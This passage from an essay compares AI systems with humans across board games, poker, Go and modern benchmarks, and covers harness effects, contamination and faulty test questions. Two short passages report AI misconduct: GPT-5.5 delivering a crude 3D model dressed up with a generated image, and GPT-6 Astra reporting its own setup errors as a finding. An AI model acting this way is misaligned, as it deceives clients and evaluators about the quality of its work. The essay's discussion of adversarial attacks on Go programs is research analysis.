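In backgammon, dice make short matches even less informative. Hans Berliner, who wrote BKG 9.8, analysed its match against Villa and concluded that Villa had played better and the program had been lucky. As late as 1998, a much stronger program, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, narrowly lost a 100-game series to the champion Malcolm Davis. Today's programs are so much stronger than people that players use them to count their own mistakes.

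Checkers is the only game labeled "solved" in the table. Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games in forty years, withdrew from the 1994 match because he was ill, so Chinook never beat him in a match. But in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team completed a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so not even Tinsley could have beaten a program that plays perfectly. Hiroki Takizawa reported the same result for Othello in a 2023 preprint.

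### Why some games fell before others

The number of possible positions partly explains the order in which machines won. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20, chess very roughly 10^45 and Go about 10^172. Shogi, in which captured pieces return to the board, has more positions than chess, and Silver and colleagues noted in 2017 that shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions. Othello has far fewer positions than chess, but Logistello won three months after Deep Blue did. Othello programs had probably been better than people for years before anyone arranged a proper match.

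The order also depended on how much effort researchers put into each game. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), Ensmenger says researchers used chess as geneticists use the fruit fly, writing hundreds of papers and thousands of programs. He argues that the success of deep search in chess drew attention away from other methods. Deep search was little use in Go, where programs passed the best players only after they learned to judge positions.

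Chance makes search harder too. In backgammon there are 21 different rolls of two dice, and a player can often play a roll in about 20 ways, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions to consider by about 400. TD-Gammon therefore relied mainly on its evaluation of positions, which it learned by self-play in the early 1990s.

In poker, hidden information creates a different problem. A bluff has no fixed value for a search to find, because its value depends on how often the player bluffs. Suppose a player can bet $100 into a $100 pot and is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. If she never bluffs, her opponent can safely fold whenever she bets. If she always bets, he should always call. Her best plan is to bet all her good hands and half of her bad ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, and her opponent, who risks $100 to win $200, breaks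 even whether he calls or folds. Libratus solved this problem well enough to beat professionals, partly with oversized bets that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), top players did not use at the time.

The poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A Texas hold'em player can have only 1,326 different hands, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that DeepMind's DeepNash program beat earlier Stratego programs in the great majority of games. But it ranked only third among the human players on the website Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*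 (2024).

Ataraxos, the program that Sokota and colleagues built, gets round the problem by sampling:

1. One network, trained on games of self-play, guesses likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. A second network plays out the candidate moves against each of these arrangements.
3. The program shifts probability towards the moves that did well, and picks its move from the result.

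Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, whereas earlier efforts had cost millions. Niemeijer played it 20 times over three weeks, and the researchers told him that it would not adapt to his play, so he was free to look for a weakness. If the games had been independent, an opponent only as strong as Niemeijer would have done as well as Ataraxos less than three times in 10,000. They weren't quite independent, because Niemeijer changed his tactics as he went along. But Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

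Games with more players are harder in theory. In a two-player game like poker, there is a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With three or more players, no strategy guarantees this, because the others may combine against one player, even by accident. In practice this did not hold programs back for long in poker, where Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. It matters more when players can make deals. In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached only expert level in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate before each move, finishing in the top 10% of an online league.

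Real-time games also require thousands of small decisions, with no pause to search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for one such game, in which players expand across a mostly hidden map. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial on the public ladder. OpenAI Five needed vastly more practice in 2019, but it played Dota 2, a much more complicated game.

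Physical games came last because a robot cannot play millions of real matches, and a simulator never reproduces the real ball or air exactly. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, trained in a simulator that its makers corrected with measurements from real flights. It won most of its races, but they were on an indoor course it had trained for, and a change in the lighting could have made it lose.

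### Forecasts for chess and Go

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It took forty years. In 1968, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978.

Forecasts for Go erred in the other direction. Shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, or longer, for a computer to beat people at Go. It took 19 years. In 2014 Nick Bostrom extended the recent trend and guessed about a decade, which was still too long.

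Simon and Newell had the right general approach but underestimated how much computing it would need. Hut's forecast would have been reasonable if Go programs had kept working the way chess programs did. A forecast based on how hard a task is for existing methods can't account for a new method.

Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Douglas Hofstadter had wrongly guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry.

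### Faster fingers and better eyes

Some of these victories owe a lot to how the machine received information and how fast it could act. Watson received the *Jeopardy!* clues as text and timed the buzzer very quickly and consistently, so Jennings and Rutter often knew an answer but could not buzz in first. OpenAI Five read the state of the game directly instead of looking at a screen, and both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in its first matches, but it could see the whole visible map at once and sometimes acted far faster than any human hand could. One of the two, Grzegorz Komincz, then won a game against a version that had to move its view around the map as people do.

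DeepMind responded by limiting later versions of AlphaStar to a human-like view and 22 actions every five seconds. These versions still reached the game's top league and ranked above 99.8% of players, so speed did not fully explain AlphaStar's success. But a few hundred people may still have been better, and DeepMind never showed that AlphaStar could beat the best of them under those limits.

Sony's engineers tried from the start to limit Ace, their table tennis robot. Michael Spranger of Sony AI said in the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) that it is "very easy to build a superhuman table tennis robot" that simply shoots the ball too fast to return. His team instead kept Ace's speed and reach close to those of a skilled athlete. But Ace still had nine cameras around the court and could measure spin by watching the logo on the ball, which a human opponent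 might reasonably consider unfair.

A defender of the design limit can fairly discount victories that depend on speed or sensors, for the same reason Ashby wanted to discount calculation. But this objection does not apply to Stratego or poker, where players take turns and nobody wins by acting quickly.

### The ring that Go programs cannot see

Players capture a group of stones in Go by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

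The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo played at a setting well above the best human level. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour. Yet amateurs beat the attacker, even though KataGo beats professionals. A single rating for each player cannot represent these results, because ratings put all players in one order.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs with the same weakness.

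KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, a modified attacker won 47% of its games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new attackers got past all of them:

- Against a May 2024 version of KataGo, which had much more practice with rings, an attacker won 56% of games with a larger ring. KataGo was examining 65,536 positions a move.
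- The researchers also alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A fresh attacker then won 81% of games at a lower setting, after less than 5% of the computing used for the defence.
- They replaced the kind of network that all these programs used with a transformer, the kind used in language models. The transformer fell for rings too.

The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only against its own copies may never meet an opponent who builds rings on purpose. In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformers, which are stronger than the old networks. But the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that this change alone will protect them against opponents who build rings.

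The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* bases the claim in its title on the fact that strong human players can beat the best programs. KataGo is superhuman if the word means winning against people who play normal Go, but not if it means having no weakness that a person can exploit. This matters for the design-limit argument because KataGo's creator, David Wu, confirmed the weakness and could presumably use it to beat his own program. But he would be relying on another machine's discovery. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attacker program found it.

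### Does a human partner help a chess engine?

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the computer mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer.

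At that time, engines still made mistakes that a careful person could catch. A human partner who always accepts the engine's move adds nothing, and one who overrules it helps only if they are right more often than the engine in those cases. As engines improved, overruling them rarely helped. People can still recognise some fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out forever although the engine rates the stronger side as winning. They can also decide which lines deserve hours of analysis.

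Correspondence chess, played over months with engines allowed, is a test of whether a human partner improves an engine's play. Nearly every game at the top now ends in a draw, so the results hardly separate one player from another. This could mean that people add nothing, or that chess is a draw with best play and the engines already play well enough to hold it. At normal speeds, a human partner is probably useless. A partner might be worth more in Go, since even a novice can learn to spot the rings of stones that KataGo misjudges.

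### What the best humans still win

No human would be the favourite in an even game of chess, Go, checkers, Othello or Stratego played in the normal way. With a head start, the best Go player can still compete. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Two stones are worth about 18 points. Shin lost the first game, then won by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Before the match he said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would favour him, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

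Some analysts had expected Shin to need as many as six stones, so the gap may be smaller than many people thought. But the time limits also helped him. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported that Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin was not confident that he could win regularly with two stones.

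Table tennis is closer. In published tests from April 2025, Sony's robot Ace won seven of 13 games against elite players but only one of seven against professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. That December, an improved version beat three of four opponents, losing only to a professional. Sony says it beat professionals again in March 2026, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). These results show that Ace can beat some professionals, but not how it would do in a long series against the world's best. Ace is also a fixed arm built for one sport. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. One rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in August 2026, but in an exhibition, not a match. The humanoids at that event had no vision of their own and relied on ten cameras around the table, according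 to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

In several other games, people are unbeaten mainly because nobody has staged a proper match. OpenAI never played the Dota 2 champions with the full set of characters, and AlphaStar never played a long series against the best StarCraft II professionals under its later limits. In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged T1, the world champions at the team game League of Legends, to play xAI's Grok 5. Grok would have to watch the screen through a camera and react no faster than a person. T1 accepted, and its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he expected to win. The match had no date as of April 2026, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*.

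## Tests beyond games and the tasks humans still win

Most intellectual work has no opponent to beat, so researchers compare machines with people by giving both the same benchmark test. The people tested are seldom the machine's makers, either individually or as a team. But a machine that outscores the specialists in a field will nearly always outscore its engineers too, since few engineers know the field as well as the specialists do.

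### How long the older tests lasted

In the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, programs got five guesses at which of 1,000 categories matched the main object in a photograph. To get a human score, the researcher Andrej Karpathy studied the categories, which include about 120 breeds of dog, and then labelled 1,500 photographs. He got 5.1% wrong. In February 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94%. This meant that a program had sorted ImageNet photographs slightly more accurately than one person, but newspapers announced that computers could see better than people.

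Tests of language came next. GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A harder version, SuperGLUE, followed because machines came close to the human score on GLUE within a year. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The science questions in GPQA are so specialised that skilled people from other fields answered only about a third correctly, even with half an hour per question and access to the web.

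| Test | Released | Human score | Machines passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2010 | 94.9% (one person) | February 2015 | About 5 years |
| GLUE | Spring 2018 | 87.1 | Mid-2019 | Just over a year |
| SuperGLUE | Spring 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 | Under 2 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% (an estimate for experts) | December 2023, by Google's account | Just over 3 years |
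| GPQA (hardest part) | November 2023 | About 70% (specialists) | September 2024 | 10 months |

The times do not shrink steadily, partly because some tests were further beyond machines' abilities than others when they were introduced. Designers also tend to discard questions that current models can answer, which almost guarantees low first scores. A low first score therefore shows that the designers have found a weakness, but it is little evidence of how long the weakness will last.

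### Puzzles without instructions

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to fit his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about five minutes per puzzle. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gave the puzzles to more than 400 people with no training. They averaged about 60%, although every puzzle was solved by someone. When the test came out in March 2025, the best models scored in the low single digits. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% in the foundation's measurements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

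ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has a few keys to press or a cell to click. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or even the aim. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score for a completed level is

min(1.15, h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed and a is the number the machine needed. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a level that the machine doesn't finish counts as zero. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

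The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played in a San Francisco test centre, with one attempt at each game. In the 25 games with public results, which are easier than the secret ones, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Every player completed one of these 25 games, but only 2 of 14 completed another.

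The machines' scores come from different versions of the test and different software settings:

| When | Model | Score | Games and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Secret games, original scoring |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Secret games, revised scoring |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Secret games, official settings |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Secret games, official settings |
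| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public games, OpenAI's settings |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Secret games, Standard harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Secret games, Provider Adapter harness |

The first row is from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. At that time, h was the second-best human's result on each level. The foundation later switched to a middling performer's result because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, and the early models still failed. The foundation stops a machine after five times the human number of actions, so even the slowest completed level earns about 4%, and a total of 0.5% means the model completed very little.

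A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% under those conditions and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder, secret games.

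The two figures for Astra also come from different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote, while the Provider Adapter preserved its reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the setting for no extra reasoning. Much of the publicity compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web had made the same comparison, but it pointed out that Astra's like-for-like figure was 62.7%.

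That is the right figure for comparing Astra with older models, but the higher one seems fairer for comparing it with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking as they played, so a machine without its earlier reasoning has a handicap that they didn't. Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, and objects only to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it. The foundation's own paper describes one such harness, from Duke University, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

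With the adapter, Astra used about half as many moves per level as the human standard, according to R&D World. This result suggests that machines went from near zero to better than typical human players in less than six months. The foundation still declined to call Astra generally intelligent, noting that the games are bounded and fully predictable.

### Hard mathematics, obscure facts and software repairs

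FrontierMath Tier 4, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a computer can check. Tier 4 has no human score, but in 2025 Epoch held a contest on easier FrontierMath problems. About 40 people in eight teams had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model by today's standards, solved about 22%.

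When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best machine score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that had defeated every model. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The size of the rise is slightly uncertain because the problem sets differ, but the corrections cannot account for much of it.

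Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 2,500 questions written by specialists in over a hundred subjects. Test-takers have to work out, for example, how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds, and translate a Roman-era tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script. The designers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and in January 2025 the best model scored below 10%. From its own tests without web search, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November and 48.4% for a version called Deep Think in February 2026. The best models of late 2026 probably score higher. No human score exists for the whole exam, but any one person would presumably do very badly, because nobody is an expert in more than a few of its subjects.

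SWE-bench Verified, a coding test from August 2024, uses 500 real bugs in public software projects. The machine gets the program and a description of the bug, and has to change the code so that it passes a hidden set of tests. Human programmers had already fixed all of these bugs, and the engineers who reviewed them estimated that an experienced colleague could fix about nine in ten in less than an hour. OpenAI measured 33% for its best system at launch. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Three months later, after an audit found serious flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI announced that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

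### Machines and people in the same contest

In the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students from about a hundred countries get two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six difficult problems. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry earned 28 of 42 points, equal to a silver medal, but took up to three days on a single problem. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI kept to the students' time limits, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 points each, enough for gold. The olympiad's own markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own. Both models failed the sixth problem, which the five students with perfect scores solved.

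Machines have since moved on to problems that no person had solved. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is, roughly, that in any network that cannot be split in two by cutting one link, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. If the proof is right, it is stronger evidence than an olympiad medal, because the model cannot have found the answer in its training text.

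Forecasting is another good test because the answers can't leak before the events happen. Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Forecasters would get about the same scores if they always gave the actual outcome a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively. Machines had already passed the general public. The institute projected that they would catch the superforecasters around the end of 2026, so last year's result is a poor guide to who is ahead now.

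Machines already appear to be better than people at persuasion. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Those participants were ordinary people, but Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against expert persuaders in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The systems did better than debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading people doesn't require being right, but it is a skill that many would have considered thoroughly human.

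### What people still do better

Humans lead most clearly in finished work that a client would pay for. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* contains 240 real projects from the freelance website Upwork. The projects took the original freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. People compare the machine's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

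The best system managed this on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 21.3%. The systems are good at sound effects, logos and reports. They have most trouble with projects in which many files must agree, such as architectural drawings and a 3D model of the same house.

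Freelancers still win nearly three projects in five, but their lead is shrinking so fast that it may not last another year. The machines' scores have risen partly because of better models and partly because of a better setup, which now includes a second agent that criticises the first one's work. Each project compares the machine with a specialist hired for that kind of job. A single freelancer who had to do all 240 projects, from architecture to audio, would probably score far below 41%.

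Humans also still do better at unsupervised office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results as they would an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to copy, Fable 5.1 included so much that the chart's point was lost.

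Hong and colleagues dropped one simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Removing tasks as machines master them keeps the average score down, so someone who looks only at the average could miss how much of the work machines can already do.

The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate on the freelance projects stayed flat, or even rose slightly, as the projects took humans longer. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, but finished in minutes some jobs that take humans many hours. The index leaves out projects that run for months or need conversations with the client, so it doesn't measure how well a machine would manage those alone.

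In open-ended research, nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and newer models have come out since, but Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra in October. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models, when a competent researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

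It is harder to judge whether people still use computers better than AI does. On OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of everyday tasks on a real desktop, people completed 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 on a revised version of the test, and in September it advertised GPT-6 Astra as the world's best model at using computers. Professional software seems to be more difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was meant to open freelance projects in the proper programs and inspect them. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with a polished picture of it from an image generator. A person who opens the model sees the deception at once, but a judge that cannot reliably use the software may miss it. People were better at inspecting such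 work in July, though the newest models may have closed some of the gap.

People have a more secure lead in physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are within their reach, but robots can do little nursing or general repair work even in highly controlled surroundings. Each year for the past fifty years, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, they would need about 34 years to become able to do half of what remains, although better AI could speed this up.

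Anthropic also calculates that robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. That figure depends on prices, while the design-limit argument is about ability. A robot that folded shirts perfectly would be better at the task than a person even if it cost ten times the person's wage.

Humans do not beat machines at every task where machines are weak. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that the best model on a test of factual recall and made-up answers scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but hardly anyone could answer questions from so many fields without looking things up.

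### Leaks and training for the test

If a model has seen a question and its answer during training, it can score well without being able to solve similar problems. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs and fixes are on the public web. FrontierMath keeps its problems private, but OpenAI paid for much of it and has had access to many of the problems and answers. That does not mean OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders cannot easily check.

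Keeping the questions secret is only a partial defence. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on those that work. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, perhaps unintentionally. Its best evidence is that Gemini 3, given grids of numbers with no mention of colours, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the tests use for those numbers.

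ARC-AGI-3 may have the same problem. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder compared its result with Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games. On Ning's test, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having practised on similar games, but they don't prove that it did. After such practice, a machine's score is a weaker guide to how it will do on a problem nobody prepared it for, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

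### Faulty questions

Errors in a benchmark usually lower machines' scores, because correct answers count as wrong. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4%, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct repairs. A flawless programmer who could not see the tests might therefore lose up to 16 percentage points. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

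Humanity's Last Exam has similar faults. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of atoms of this artificial element, and it is probably not a gas.

Errors in tests can also inflate machines' scores. Some coding tests are too lenient and accept incorrect fixes. And if a model matches the official answer on many questions where that answer is wrong, the most likely explanation is that it has seen the answers.

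### Which humans, and how much time?

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, the scores researchers use to represent human performance, and concluded that most were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons. Bored or badly paid test-takers can make a machine look superhuman, while a baseline that takes the best result from a group can make it look weaker than a typical person. The human score for ImageNet came from a single researcher. The human figure for MMLU was an estimate based partly on the scores of top candidates in real exams, and no group of people sat the whole test. The headline figure for ARC-AGI-3, that humans solve 100%, makes people look much more reliable than they were in the public games, where 42% of attempts succeeded.

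Short time limits favour machines, which read and write much faster than people. In a 2024 study by the research organisation METR, AI agents and human experts worked on the same machine-learning problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents, because they kept making progress after the agents stalled. Those agents are now obsolete, but a comparison at a single time limit could still be misleading about which side is better.

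Machines and people also work under different limits, which makes them even harder to compare. The freelance index allows a machine up to 24 hours, and most of the original freelancers worked for less time than that. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves, not the machine's computing or the person's thinking. Astra's two runs on the secret games cost about $26,000 and $19,000, while the human testers received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved.

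Poor settings understate what a machine can do, as OpenAI complained of the official harness, and choosing the best of several runs overstates it. According to The Next Web, *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that five results had changed after publication. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI listed for its rival Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run, and a specialist at another company said that late changes are routine. A lead of two or three points in a developer's own table is therefore very weak evidence that one machine is better than another.

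The choice of tasks probably misleads more than any of these. Benchmark designers prefer questions that a computer can mark, and developers can train their models with the same kind of marking. Hong and colleagues think this is one reason machines surpass people on one benchmark after another while their effect on the economy grows more slowly. Astra can solve nearly every Tier 4 problem because each has an answer to check, but it had no such check to show that its pilot experiment was badly set up.

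## Do wins at separate tasks add up to greater intelligence?

A machine that beats everyone at chess has only narrow superiority, and a thousand such machines would not prove that people can build one with general superiority. Many people think the record proves it anyway. They seldom spell out their reasoning, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines already do better than their makers at many intellectual tasks.
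2. The tasks at which people still do better are becoming fewer.
3. Therefore machines will one day do better at nearly all of them.
4. A machine that does better than its makers at nearly all intellectual tasks is more intelligent than they are.
5. Therefore people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves.

The record supports the claims that machines lead at many tasks and that the list of tasks at which people still lead is shrinking. But that list could keep shrinking forever and still be long. Suppose people lead at 1,000 tasks this year, 600 next year, then 520, then 504, with each year's drop a fifth of the one before. The list would never fall below 500 tasks.

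The argument also moves from a claim about many machines to a claim about one. Each task could have a machine that beats people at it, such as one program for chess and another for translation, without any machine beating people at more than one task. Engineers could put a thousand such programs in one box, with a switch that picks the right program for each task. The box would outdo its makers at a thousand tasks, but it could not do a new one, or one that needed two of its programs to work together in a way nobody had planned.

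### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, accused optimists in the field of the "first-step fallacy", a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat an early success as progress towards a distant goal without any reason to think the same path leads there. Dreyfus liked his brother Stuart's comparison of this reasoning to that of a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the moon.

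Dreyfus was thinking of programs made of explicit rules. They could solve puzzles and prove simple theorems, and their developers expected everyday common sense to follow. Dreyfus thought it would not, because common sense is not a set of rules, and he was largely right about those programs. In 1967 he lost a chess game to one of them, MIT's Mac Hack, which delighted his critics. By his own reasoning, though, a win at chess did not bring machines closer to general intelligence.

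The comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because climbing trees has an obvious limit. Deep Blue's method also had a clear limit, since it relied on deep search and Go has too many moves for that. For today's methods, the clearest candidate for such a limit is the need for a reliable score during training. Inferring from a model's success in mathematics that it will soon excel at foreign policy is therefore much the same mistake as the monkey's, though the inference is safer for tasks that a computer can check. The fallacy also concerns first steps, so the comparison would be weaker if AI had already made most of the necessary progress.

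### Moravec's rising water

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the optimists a better picture in a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He compared human skills to a landscape and computer performance to water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands, already under water, and chess and theorem proving were foothills. The peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected the water to cover by about 2048.

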